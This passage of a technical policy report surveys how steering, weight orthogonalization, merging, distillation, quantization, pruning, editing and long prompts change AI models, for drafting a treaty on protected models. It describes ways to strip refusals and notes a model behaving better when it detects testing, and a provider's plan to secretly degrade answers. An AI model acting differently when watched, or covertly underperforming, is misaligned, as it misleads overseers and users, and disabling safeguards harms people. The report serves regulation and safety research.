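Someone could also store the edit as an adapter and leave the original file unchanged. The correction *−ddᵀW* is one column multiplied by one row, which is the form of a rank-1 LoRA adapter. For an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix, it takes up 16,384 numbers. A ban extended to anyone who "adds trained weights" would not cover this adapter, because nobody trained its numbers.

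### Adding a constant

Changing the matrices cannot reproduce steering with a fixed vector, because doubling a matrix's input always doubles its output. In the example, adding *c* = (1, −1) changes the output for the input (1, 2) from (4, 7) to (5, 6). Doubling the input to (2, 4) gives (8, 14) before steering and (9, 13) after it. A matrix *W′* that produced (5, 6) for the first input would produce (10, 12) for the second, not (9, 13), so no *W′* works for both.

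A bias solves this, because a layer adds the bias regardless of its input. If the layer computes *Wz + b*, replacing *b* with *b + c* has exactly the same effect as steering. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, use this fact to put fine-tuning, LoRA and steering vectors into one formula:

*h′ = (W + m₁ΔW)z + (b + m₂Δb)*

*ΔW* and *Δb* are the changes to the matrix and the bias, and *m₁* and *m₂* set their strength. Standard LoRA changes only the matrix, a steering vector changes only the bias, and fine-tuning may change both.

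Glass and colleagues write that a constant "cannot be absorbed into weights", while Xu and colleagues treat the same constant as a change in the model's parameters. They differ only in wording, since Glass and colleagues use "weights" to mean the matrices, but in a treaty that difference could decide a case. A bias is a stored number fixed by training, so a definition of "weights" should explicitly include biases. Some models have no bias at the relevant point, and an engineer would have to add one, along with the code that uses it. The drafter would do best to give the mathematical exception for constants no legal effect, because the model's answers are the same whether the constant is in a bias, a settings file or a line of code.

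Some steering has no equivalent edit to the existing weights. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes activation capping, which is meant to keep a model in its usual role as a helpful assistant. The researchers measured how far activations normally lie along a direction associated with that role. While the model runs, their code checks how far each activation lies along this direction, raises that amount to a set minimum if it is lower, and otherwise changes nothing. The size of the correction depends on the input, so neither a fixed matrix nor a fixed bias in the same place can reproduce it.

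| Steering operation | Formula | Equivalent change in the stored model |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a direction | *h − d(dᵀh)* | Edit every matrix and bias that writes into the activations |
| Add a constant | *h + c* | Edit a bias, or add one |
| Raise the amount of a direction to a minimum *τ* | *h* + max(0, *τ − dᵀh*)*d* | None in the existing matrices and biases |

An inspector would also need to know the strength of any steering, because the presence of a vector alone indicates little about the model's behavior. Xu and colleagues varied the strength of weight changes, adapters and steering vectors in two models with 7 and 9 billion weights, and all three had similar effects. The model's tendency toward the target concept rose roughly in proportion to strength at first, then leveled off. Answer quality was highest near zero strength and declined as the change grew stronger in either direction.

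### Steering with trained vectors

Researchers can often calculate a steering vector from recorded activations without training, but they can also train one. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) describes a method that adds a trained vector to each layer's output. This counts as steering because it shifts the activations, and as fine-tuning because it adds trained weights. A treaty that banned fine-tuning but permitted steering would need to specify which rule applies.

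In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) steered models by attaching small trainable functions to the layers' outputs and training only those, which amounted to 0.04 percent of the model's parameters. Averaged across tasks and models, accuracy came within 0.2 to 0.9 percent of full fine-tuning. They attribute this to small shifts in activations and in weights having nearly the same effect on a layer's output, provided the activation shift comes late enough in the layer.

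Steering and fine-tuning are not fully equivalent. A layer adds a newly computed part to its input and outputs the sum. Fine-tuning can adjust the computed part without changing the input, whereas steering at the end of the layer acts on the sum. When Adila and colleagues trained both kinds of change together and forced them to learn different things, results improved by up to 3.8 percent over either one alone.

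These results matter most for a ban that aims to prevent capability gains, because trained steering can teach a model a task almost as well as fine-tuning does. If the ban defined fine-tuning by the name of the method, a developer who wanted to avoid it could point to real technical differences between steering and fine-tuning. For example, *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) shows that a steering vector and an ordinary bias receive different gradients in training, even though each only adds a constant.

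### How much of refusal one direction controls

Arditi and colleagues show that a very simple edit can disable refusals while leaving most other abilities intact. For the largest model in each of the five families they studied, orthogonalization changed scores on a broad knowledge test by at most 1.4 percentage points. Llama-3 70B's score fell from 79.9 to 79.8 percent. Scores on a test of truthfulness fell consistently, by 1.0 to 3.5 points, perhaps because that test includes questions about stereotypes and conspiracy theories that are close to what models refuse. An inspector who ran only ordinary capability tests would probably not notice the edit.

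Tests of refusal can mislead an inspector too, because the result may depend on the model's standing instructions. Arditi and colleagues gave the edited models 159 harmful requests. Llama-2 7B complied with 79.9 percent of them without standing instructions, but with 22.6 percent when given the developer's default instructions, which include safety guidelines. The edited Qwen 7B complied with about three-quarters with or without its default instructions, and giving it the Llama instructions made no significant difference. An inspector should therefore test a model under several sets of instructions, and also with none.

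Researchers have since found that refusal involves more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of requests the model lacks the ability to fulfill and of questions too vague to answer. Each kind had its own direction, and some pairs of directions were nearly perpendicular. Removing only one direction stopped between 0 and 73.5 percent of the refusals of prompts that a model should decline, depending on the direction and the model. The 11 kinds also shared a large common component, and removing it suppressed refusals broadly in all three models tested.

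*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports several directions that independently influence refusal, though the effect weakened as the researchers looked for more directions. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a direction for harmfulness from a direction for refusal. A model could still represent a request as harmful after an attack had suppressed the refusal. Guo and colleagues found a similar split in fine-tuned models.

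A treaty should not define the banned operation as removing "the refusal direction", because a model may have several such directions and an edit may weaken one without removing it. The original edit is still as effective on the models where Arditi and colleagues tried it, but it is unclear how well either paper's results apply to frontier models. Joad and colleagues tested models of about 7 to 9 billion weights, and Arditi and colleagues cautioned that their findings might not generalize to larger or proprietary models. For a model whose weights stay with a custodian, it is safer to assume that someone with full access could find an edit that works.

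### What later training does to the edit

Glass and colleagues tested how fine-tuning for ordinary purposes affects orthogonalized models. They edited the weights of five open models, each with 3 to 14 billion weights, to suppress refusals, using full removal on three models and partial removal on two. They then trained every weight of the edited models in two experiments. One used supervised training on a general collection of questions and answers, of which roughly 0.1 percent were refusals. The other used reinforcement learning, with a second model scoring the answers.

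The table gives the share of 100 harmful requests that each model refused.

| Model | Original | After the edit | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
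| Mean | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.07 |

Supervised training restored much of the lost refusal behavior, and all of it in SOLAR-10.7B, while reinforcement learning restored almost none. The two experiments used different data and settings, so they do not show that one method is better at restoring refusals. Glass and colleagues think the content of the training explains the recovery, since the supervised data contained refusals for the model to imitate, but they did not test this by varying the share of refusals.

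They also checked whether training had reversed the edit itself. Orthogonalization reduces how strongly a weight matrix can write in direction *d*, a strength that is the length of the row *dᵀW*. The recovery ratio is the fraction of the lost strength that training restored:

*ρ = (‖dᵀW(trained)‖ − ‖dᵀW(edited)‖) / (‖dᵀW(original)‖ − ‖dᵀW(edited)‖)*

A ratio of 0 means that the edit is intact, and 1 means that the original strength has returned. Half of the 20 training runs tested an edit that suppressed refusals, and the other half tested one that shortened answers. The average ratio across all runs was 0.004, and no run exceeded 0.02. For the models that regained their refusals under supervised training, the average was about 0.010. The ratio did not correlate significantly with how much of the original behavior returned.

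Training did change the weights along *d*, but in a pattern almost unrelated to the one the edit had removed. The models must therefore have regained their refusals in some other way, which Glass and colleagues did not identify.

So the size of a change in a model's weights can differ from the size of the change in its behavior. After supervised training, Qwen3-14B refused 86 percent of the harmful requests, close to its original 99 percent, but its weights still contained nearly all of the edit, along with the changes from training. An inspector who tested only for refusals might take it for a slightly weakened version of the original, while one who looked only for the edit might conclude that the model would comply with almost anything.

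The same problem affects remedies. If a treaty body caught a company with an orthogonalized model, it might order the company to retrain the model to refuse harmful requests again. Even if that worked, the retrained model could still differ from the registered one in unknown ways. Ordering the company to delete the altered copy and reload the registered weights would avoid this.

Safety edits can fail in the same way. A developer might strengthen a desirable behavior by doing the reverse of orthogonalization, increasing what the weights write along that behavior's direction. If a customer later fine-tunes the model, the edit may remain in the weights but no longer have its effect. Glass and colleagues recommend testing the behavior again after any further training. They prefer steering at run time when the provider controls the inference code, because the provider can recalculate the vector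 for the newly trained model.

### Steering as a safety and research tool

The arithmetic that removes refusals also has beneficial uses. *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) describes reducing social bias by subtracting the part of an activation that lies along a bias direction. This is the projection formula with a different *d*. *Shifting Perspectives* (2025) describes adding a separate vector for each of eight kinds of bias to reduce them. In *ORBIT*, Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) steer several traits at once and can make a model more cautious, empathetic and concise without updating its parameters. They also tested the method on deception and "evil". An inspector could not tell a good use from a bad one by the formula, and would have to look at what the direction does to the model.

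Steering meant to make models safer can work poorly. When Joad and colleagues used it to strengthen refusals, the models refused harmless requests nearly as often as harmful ones. At the strengths they reported, steering along most directions made the models refuse almost everything. They concluded that this kind of steering is too coarse to serve as a principled safety mechanism.

Steering has a stronger record as a research tool. An interpretability researcher who thinks a direction represents a concept can steer along it and see whether the model's behavior changes as predicted, which is better evidence than a correlation. Developers also use steering to check their safety tests, because a model that can detect that it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use.

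Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes such a check. Anthropic weakened three directions related to being tested or observed and ran the model through 200 scenarios. Weakening the direction that concerned acting differently when observed made the model mention less often that it might be in a test. It also increased misaligned behavior, such as accepting claims of authorization that the model could not verify. The other two had smaller and less consistent effects. Some unrelated control directions affected misbehavior by a comparable amount, so the result is only suggestive. Even so, a ban on all steering would rule out one of the few ways to examine this problem in a frontier model. Such experiments do not require making the altered model available to the public.

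Anthropic also planned to use steering in a public product. The original system card, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, described a safeguard against customers using Fable 5 to develop competing frontier models. If the safeguard detected such work, it would make the model less effective through altered prompts, steering vectors or small trained add-ons, without telling the customer. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. After strong objections, it abandoned the hidden approach within 48 hours and began visibly passing such requests to a weaker model.

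The episode shows that a provider can plan to steer a frontier model for selected requests only. Under a treaty, a custodian might want to do the same as a safeguard, and a general ban on steering would prevent it. But a custodian could also use steering to weaken refusals for a favored customer. Neither checking the weights file, which steering leaves unchanged, nor testing from an ordinary account would reveal this. If a treaty permits steering in a public service, the regulator should record the vectors, their strengths and the conditions that trigger them, and inspectors should check the running code.

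## Merging, distilling, compressing and editing models

Companies change models for many reasons unrelated to refusals. They may merge two models to combine their skills, train a small model to imitate a large one, or round the weights so the model runs on cheaper chips. These operations can weaken or strengthen refusals as a side effect, and several involve no training.

| Operation | What goes in | What the computer does | What comes out | Training |
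|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging in fixed proportions | Two or more versions of a model | Averages or adds their weights | One model of the same size | None |
| Merging in searched proportions | The same, plus a scored test | Tries many mixtures and keeps the best | One model of the same size | Disputable |
| Distillation | A teacher's outputs and a student model | Trains the student to reproduce the outputs | A changed student and an unchanged teacher | Yes, of the student |
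| Quantization | One model, sometimes with sample text | Rounds the weights | A smaller file | Usually none |
| Pruning | One model, sometimes with sample text | Deletes weights or whole layers | A smaller model | Often some afterward |
| Knowledge editing | One model and a new fact | Calculates a small change to a few matrices | A model of the same size | Little or none |
| Unlearning | One model and material to forget | Makes the model worse at that material | Usually a model of the same size | Usually |

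### Merging

Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, define merging as combining the parameters of several networks into one model "without additional training". The merged model costs no more to run than one of its sources. The simplest method is a weighted average:

*W(merged) = λ₁W₁ + λ₂W₂, where λ₁ + λ₂ = 1*

Task arithmetic, which *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) introduced, works with differences instead. Subtracting a base model's weights from those of a fine-tuned version gives a task vector, *τ*, which contains everything that the fine-tuning changed. Anyone who has several task vectors can add them to the base in chosen amounts:

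*W(merged) = W(base) + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂*

A negative *λ* subtracts a task vector. The table works through an example with only three weights.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Math version | 1.4 | 2.0 | −1.2 |
| Medical version | 1.0 | 1.6 | −0.8 |
| Math task vector | 0.4 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Medical task vector | 0 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Average of the two versions | 1.2 | 1.8 | −1.0 |
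| Base plus both task vectors | 1.4 | 1.6 | −1.0 |
| Base minus the math task vector | 0.6 | 2.0 | −0.8 |

In the third column, the two changes cancel, so the merged model loses both. TIES and DARE are refinements designed to reduce such conflicts. TIES drops the smallest changes and resolves conflicting signs, and DARE drops changes at random and enlarges the rest.

Merging works well only between closely related models. Two networks trained separately may learn the same features but store them in different places, so averaging their weights mixes unrelated numbers. Song and Zheng explain that fine-tuned versions of one base model avoid this problem because they inherit its arrangement of features. Open models have many close relatives, and public sites host tens of thousands of merges. Most relatives of a closed frontier model belong to its developer: the base model from before safety training,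 copies saved at various stages, and in-house specialist models.

Developers already use methods related to fine-tuning, such as model merging. Cohere's report on its model, *Command A* (2025), describes merging as a core part of training, in which separate teams build specialist models that the company then combines. Under a ban on training, a developer could finish its specialists before the ban took effect and merge them afterward. This would produce a new model without any training after the ban began.

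A compute limit would not cover the merge either. Averaging two models with a trillion weights each takes about 3 × 10^12 FLOP. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require approval at 10^22 FLOP, roughly three billion times as much.

### Merges found by search

Merging models requires choosing how much each one contributes. *ACLArena* (2026), a study of agents that learn several skills, describes both giving every specialist an equal share and searching a grid of possible shares. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024) uses an evolutionary algorithm that varies the mixture separately for each layer and can also rearrange the path that data take through the layers. According to *Model Merging* (2026), such searches can find strong merges but require a lot of computation because they must test candidates repeatedly.

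That is a lot of compute only by the standards of merging. Running a model takes roughly two operations per weight per token. A search that tested 100 mixtures of trillion-weight models on a million tokens each would need about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, a fiftieth of the draft's approval level.

Whether searching for the best merge proportions counts as training is debatable. Like evolution strategies, the search adjusts numbers to raise a score, but it adjusts a few dozen or a few hundred proportions rather than billions of weights. A company could fairly describe the same project as "merging without training" or as "optimization". A definition based on the resulting weights would cover both searched merges and those with fixed proportions. If the ban aims to prevent capability gains, searched merges deserve more attention because the search selects for performance.

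### What merging does to safety behavior

An early study by Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024), *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, tested several popular merging methods and found that these methods transferred misalignment along with expertise.

Later work shows that merging's effect on safety depends on both the original model and the model merged into it. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) built 120 merged models from three open ones. They merged each original separately with a math specialist and with an "uncensored" version altered to refuse less, using four methods at five strengths. They then gave each merged model 400 harmful requests and counted an answer as harmful only if two automatic judges agreed.

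| Original model | Harmful answers before merging | After merging with the math specialist | After merging with the uncensored version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | As low as 9% | Up to 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | As low as 7% | Up to 54% |
| Mistral-7B | 48% | 51–65% | 51–65% |

The choice of merging method made little difference (at most 3.5 percentage points). Merging in the math specialist probably left the two well-protected models about as safe as before. Their apparent improvement came largely from how the judges scored requests for copyrighted text. Mistral, which started with weak safeguards, became less safe with either model merged in. Ma and colleagues also caution that a merged model can pass a test with fixed requests and still fail under deliberate attack, often because the original model had the same weakness.

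A developer can also weaken safeguards by blending a chat model with its own base model, even if neither was trained to be harmful. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports results for such blends of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Scores on a test of toxic language got worse as the share of the base model rose, until they roughly matched the base model's. Scores for hazardous knowledge barely changed. The researchers argue that these blends add no new risk because anyone can already download the base model. That argument would not hold for a frontier model whose base version has never left the developer or custodian.

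A half-and-half merge of two models can behave very differently from the average of its sources. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) trained one version of a small model, Gemma-3-1B, to grade how harmful a medical prompt is, and another to refuse harmful prompts. The first graded 77.0 percent of prompts correctly, and the second refused 88.0 percent of adversarial requests. Half-and-half merges of the two still refused 81 to 85 percent of those requests, but graded at most 12.9 percent of prompts correctly.

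The two task vectors were almost perpendicular, so they did not oppose each other. But the refusal training had used far more data and had changed the weights four to five times as much in every layer, so it dominated the merge. When Choudhary and colleagues repeated the refusal training with matched amounts of data, three of the four merging methods still lost the grading skill. The fourth, a combination of DARE and TIES, recovered some of it (20.0 percent) but refused only 29.2 percent of adversarial requests. This is only one pair of skills in a very small model, but it shows that a regulator cannot approve a merged model just by approving the models that went into it, even when both are meant to improve safety.

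Merging can also restore safety that fine-tuning has weakened. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, fine-tuned models with adapters and compared each layer's change with the difference between the original safety-trained model and its base. They merged only the layers whose change departed too far from the direction of that difference, combining each with the matching layer of an adapter trained on safe answers. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on math problems had raised its share of harmful answers from 11.3 to 28.3 percent. The selective merge lowered it to 8.8 percent, while accuracy on the math test stayed at about 78 percent. The merging step runs on an ordinary processor, although someone has to train the safe adapter first.

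Developers can also subtract task vectors to make models safer. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* reports that this can reduce toxic output, and *Task Vector Bases* (2025) lists later uses against untruthfulness, social bias and hallucination. As with steering, though, the same subtraction can also remove good behavior.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The student may learn from the teacher's text alone or from the probabilities behind it. Suppose the teacher gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. An ordinary customer sees only the token that the software picked, while someone with access to the scores sees all three numbers. With the probabilities, the student's loss at that point in the text is

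*L = − Σ p(teacher) × log p(student)*

where the sum runs over the possible tokens. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

Distillation does not change the teacher's weights or inference code, and the teacher's input consists of ordinary requests. An inspector who compared the teacher with its registered configuration would correctly find no modification.

Distillation does change the student model, and whether the ban covers that change depends on whether the student was already protected. If it was, distillation is fine-tuning on machine-written answers, and the ban already covers it. If the student is a new or unprotected model, a ban on altering protected models doesn't apply. Distillation is then closer to copying, and drafters who want to restrict it need a separate rule on how people may use a protected model's outputs.

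Distillation copies a model inexactly, and it is hard to predict which traits will carry over. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), students picked up a teacher's benchmark-related behavior even when they trained only on sequences of numbers that the teacher had generated. When the researchers gave teachers a hidden rule to refuse when a certain trigger appeared, students that learned from text inherited little of it, while students that learned from the teacher's probabilities could inherit substantially more.

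Other work describes how distillation can transfer character as well as skill. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) summarizes 2025 research on "subliminal learning", in which a student acquires a teacher's traits from data unrelated to those traits. In *Imprinting* (2026), students learned tasks from teachers that differed in whether they would accept harm to people to achieve an operational goal. Each student's later decisions shifted toward those of its teacher. *Reliability-Safety Trade-off in AI Distillation* (2026) adds that a student can inherit its teacher's refusal policies, including mistakes about which requests are hazardous.

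A student model does not necessarily inherit its teacher's safety or faults. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that distillation on harmless tasks made students from several model families more likely to comply with harmful requests, much as ordinary fine-tuning can. The teacher in *SafeSteer* (2026) refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, but its students learned safer behavior without refusing harmless requests so often.

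Distillation also weakens limits on training computation, because the student benefits from work already done on the teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, recommend that regulators assume distillation reduces the training computation needed by a factor of up to about ten. On that assumption, a student trained with 3 × 10^23 FLOP could be as capable as a model trained from scratch with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is three times the limit on new models in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Harned, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, describes a company that keeps a large teacher out of the European market and sells only the smaller student there. He notes, however, that EU law also allows regulators to classify a model by its capabilities.

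Anyone who can query a protected model can collect its outputs for distillation. A custodian could forbid customers to train on the outputs, withhold token probabilities and look for accounts that request answers in bulk. These measures would make distillation harder but not impossible, because the text alone contains a good deal of useful training information.

The custodian itself might distill a protected model into a cheaper one and offer it under the old name. A ban on altering the original would not prevent this, but a rule allowing only the registered configuration to serve customers would.

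### Quantization

Developers usually train and release models with 16 bits for each weight. Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits, often 8 or 4, to save memory and speed up inference. With 4 bits, each weight can take only 16 values. The software divides the weights into small groups, chooses a step size for each group and rounds every weight to the nearest step.

For example, with a step of 0.05, the file stores the weights 0.31, −0.12, 0.07 and −0.28 as the whole numbers 6, −2, 1 and −6, along with the step. When the model runs, these become 0.30, −0.10, 0.05 and −0.30. Every weight has changed slightly, but the file is about a quarter of its former size. Simple rounding needs no data, but two common 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ, use sample text to choose rounded values that change the model's outputs less.

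Operators routinely quantize models and often check only whether the compressed copy is still capable. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested whether that check is enough on 51 combinations of model and format, using six models of up to about 7 billion weights. In nine combinations, answer quality held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by at least 10 percentage points. The worst case was a GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B, whose quality score rose by 8.5 points while its refusal rate dropped by 68.2 points. Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies were among these nine. Formats with 5, 6 or 8 bits changed refusals by less than 3 points.

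Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three chat models of 3 to 4 billion weights with their compressed copies and found smaller effects that differed in direction. When given the start of a harmful reply, the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B continued it in 24.2 percent of cases, compared with 18.0 percent for the original. Human labels suggested a larger increase, of 19.4 points, but with a wide margin of error. The 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8 percent of a set of jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around refusals, compared with 45.0 percent for the original. But it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognizing harm. It refused plainly worded harmless requests about as often as the original did. The third model showed no significant change, and neither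 did any 8-bit copy.

The two studies disagree about particular cases. For Llama-3.2-3B compressed with AWQ, Kadadekar reports that refusals fell 22.7 points, while Kaya found no shift in compliance. They used different prompts, which may explain part of the gap. Kaya's experiments suggest another reason, since two copies of the same model can have different rounding errors.

To test this, Kaya made models whose weights differed from the original's by as much as the 4-bit copy's did, but in a random pattern. On average, these random changes had almost no effect on refusals. Reversing the sign of the real rounding error pushed behavior in the opposite direction, and doubling the error roughly doubled the effect. The effect therefore depended on the pattern of the rounding error as well as its size. A copy of Llama-3.2-3B with only half the real error complied with jailbreak prompts 5.8 percentage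 points less often, although a standard measure of how well it predicts text hardly changed.

An inspector needs to compare rates over many requests rather than individual answers. In the main test, at most 35 percent of the 8-bit copies' replies exactly matched the original models' replies, and the judge's verdict changed for 3 to 10 percent of the prompts, but overall rates stayed about the same. A rule that every output must stay the same would forbid even 8-bit quantization.

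Operators can also quantize the cache in which the software keeps some activations from earlier tokens to avoid recalculating them as the model writes. Rounding these numbers changes the core computation but not the weights file. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B refused 65.3 percent of a set of harmful requests with an unquantized cache, 65.0 percent with a 4-bit cache and 34.7 percent with a 2-bit one. The overall rate can conceal changes on particular requests. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B's rate fell only from 35.6 to 33.4 percent, but the model complied with a fifth of the requests it had previously refused. A registered configuration should therefore include the number format of the cache as well as that of the weights.

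A change labeled "quantization" is not necessarily harmless. Some methods combine rounding with fine-tuning, and *Q-resafe* (2025) includes tests in which the data used during quantization contained harmful instructions and answers. Kadadekar also cites Egashira and colleagues (2024), who built models that behave well at full precision but misbehave once quantized. If a treaty permits compression, inspectors should test the compressed copy that customers will use as well as the original.

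### Pruning

Pruning removes part of a model. Some methods set individual weights to zero, and others delete whole layers. A common method for deleting layers runs sample text through the model, measures how much each layer changes its input, and removes the layers that change it least. Deleting layers this way involves no training, but it usually damages the model enough that the developer trains it briefly afterward, a step known as healing.

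In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed between an eighth and a quarter of the layers from four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights. This cut the models' refusal rates on unsafe requests from 66 to 97 percent down to 29 to 51 percent. The pruned models also lost nearly all their ability to do math or call software tools, so an inspector would notice such crude pruning at once.

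The signs are less obvious after healing. Qwen2.5-1.5B originally refused 97 percent of unsafe requests, but it was overcautious and also refused 51 percent of harmless ones. Dhoka and colleagues healed one pruned copy with a mixture that included safety examples, and it was overcautious again. Another copy, healed without safety examples, refused 50 percent of unsafe requests and 6 percent of harmless ones. The final model's caution depended largely on the healing data. Because healing is fine-tuning, an exemption for pruning should not automatically extend to it.

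Engineers can also prune models to make them safer. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) reports that removing weights linked to unsafe output raised the refusal rate on one test from 55.7 to 93.2 percent. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes reducing harmful output by pruning selected weights, which also made refusals more frequent in models that had received safety training. Together with the results on layer pruning, these findings mean that the share of weights removed is a poor predictor of the effect on safeguards.

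### Knowledge editing and unlearning

Knowledge editing changes one fact in a model and tries to leave the rest alone. A well-known approach treats some of the weight matrices as lookup tables. One list of activations, *k*, represents a subject such as a country, and the matrix turns it into another list, *Wk*, that carries facts about the subject, such as the name of its president. After an election, an engineer wants the matrix to produce a new list, *v*, instead. The smallest change to the matrix that achieves this is

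*W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)*

Let *W* have the rows (2, 1) and (1, 3), and let *k* = (1, 1), so that *Wk* = (3, 4). To change this output to *v* = (5, 4), the formula adds 1 to both numbers in the top row, which gives the rows (3, 2) and (1, 3). The output stays the same for inputs perpendicular to *k*, such as (1, −1), which still gives (1, −2). But for (1, 0), which partly overlaps with *k*, the output changes from (2, 1) to (3, 1). In a language model, such overlap can disturb related facts, and practical methods include extra terms to limit this effect.

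The correction is one column multiplied by one row, as in weight orthogonalization, and needs very little computation. Afdideh and colleagues cite Hacker and Holweg's argument that the EU's computation-based test for modified models may therefore miss knowledge editing. Engineers often find *v* through a short gradient search, but the search adjusts only *v* and not the weights, so a company could deny having trained the model.

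The formula works the same way whether the new fact is true or false, so it could be used to correct an outdated drug dose or insert a dangerous one. Tests of general ability would be unlikely to reveal the edit, because they would need to include a question about that particular drug.

Unlearning aims to remove something, such as private data, copyrighted text or knowledge of how to make a weapon. Some methods subtract a task vector or prune selected weights. Others train the model with a loss that rewards failure on the material to forget and success on everything else:

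*L = L(keep) − β × L(forget)*

The number *β* sets how strongly the training pushes the model away from the unwanted material. This version is fine-tuning, so a general ban would forbid it even when it makes a model safer. The result needs careful testing, because training may only suppress the answers and leave the knowledge in the weights, as safety training often does.

The purpose of removing a model's knowledge also depends on the material chosen. A custodian could remove knowledge of how to culture a dangerous virus, and a government could remove knowledge of a massacre it denies. An inspector could easily tell these projects apart with the list of material to be removed, but probably not with only the weights from before and after.

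## Learned prompts, long contexts and memory

Merging, compression and editing produce a new set of weights. People can also adapt a model without changing its weights, either by changing the input or by storing extra numbers that the software supplies with the input. Some of these operations are ordinary use, while others differ from fine-tuning only in where the trained numbers are stored. The table lists them from least to most like training.

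| Operation | What changes | Gradients | What remains after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction | The input | No | Nothing, unless someone saves the text |
| Many examples in the input | The input | No | Nothing, unless someone saves the text |
| Automatically optimized text | The input | Usually not | A reusable text |
| Soft prompt | Vectors added before the input | Yes | A small file of trained numbers |
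| Trained cache | Vectors added at every layer | Yes | A larger file of trained numbers |
| Test-time training | The weights, for one input | Usually | Nothing, if the software restores the weights |
| Continual learning | The weights, lastingly | Usually | New weights |

Afdideh and colleagues class instructions, examples and optimized text as "context injection", which leaves the model's weights unchanged, but they class soft prompts and continual learning as updates to its parameters.

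### Learning from many examples

If a prompt shows a model a few sorted messages from bank customers before a new one, the model will usually sort the new one by the same pattern, which is called in-context learning. Early models had little room for examples. GPT-3 accepted 2,048 tokens, according to *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025), while later models accept 128,000 or more, enough for hundreds or thousands of examples.

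A handful of examples in a prompt may teach a model little. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Min and colleagues gave the examples random labels, and models did nearly as well on several classification tasks as with correct labels. The examples apparently helped by showing the format and the kind of input to expect. The same paper found that examples helped proprietary models less than open ones, which it attributes to the proprietary models' stronger prior knowledge.

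Longer sets of examples can improve performance more, but the gain depends on the task and the model. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with up to 128 examples. Accuracy on classification rose steadily with the number of examples. For mathematics, where each example included a worked solution, the results depended on whether the model reasons in writing before it answers. Qwen3-14B, which does, solved 66.2 percent of geometry problems with 16 examples and 73.1 percent with 128, and its reasoning became 24 percent shorter. With written reasoning switched off, it solved 65.8 percent with the same 128 examples. Llama-3.3-70B, which was not built to reason this way, sometimes did worse with more examples.

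The choice and order of examples also matter. Picking the examples most similar to the question helped with bank messages but hurt in mathematics, where two problems can look alike and need different methods. In reasoning tasks, shuffling the examples had a larger effect when there were more of them. On one mathematics task with 64 examples, a better order alone improved performance by as much as 5.4 percentage points. A regulator therefore could not estimate a long prompt's effect by counting its examples.

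Adding more context eventually stops helping. In *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026), which covers languages with little training data, most of the gain came by about 16,000 to 65,000 tokens. Performance then leveled off and sometimes fell, although the limit was a million tokens. *AdapShot* (2026) cites a study by Zou and colleagues that helps explain why the useful amount of context varies. Models handled 64,000 tokens when they only had to find similar examples, but the performance of some declined at 16,000 when they had to learn from all the examples.

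Customers can combine examples with other permitted methods. *Video models are in-context learners* (2026) reports that two video models, Omni 1.1 and Seedance 2.5, made fewer errors on visual tasks when given more examples. Combining examples with repeated attempts improved results by more than the sum of their separate effects. The researchers picked the best attempt by checking it against the right answer, so their figures are an upper limit on what a customer could achieve.

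Long contexts can also weaken a model's refusals, as Anil and colleagues reported in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024).

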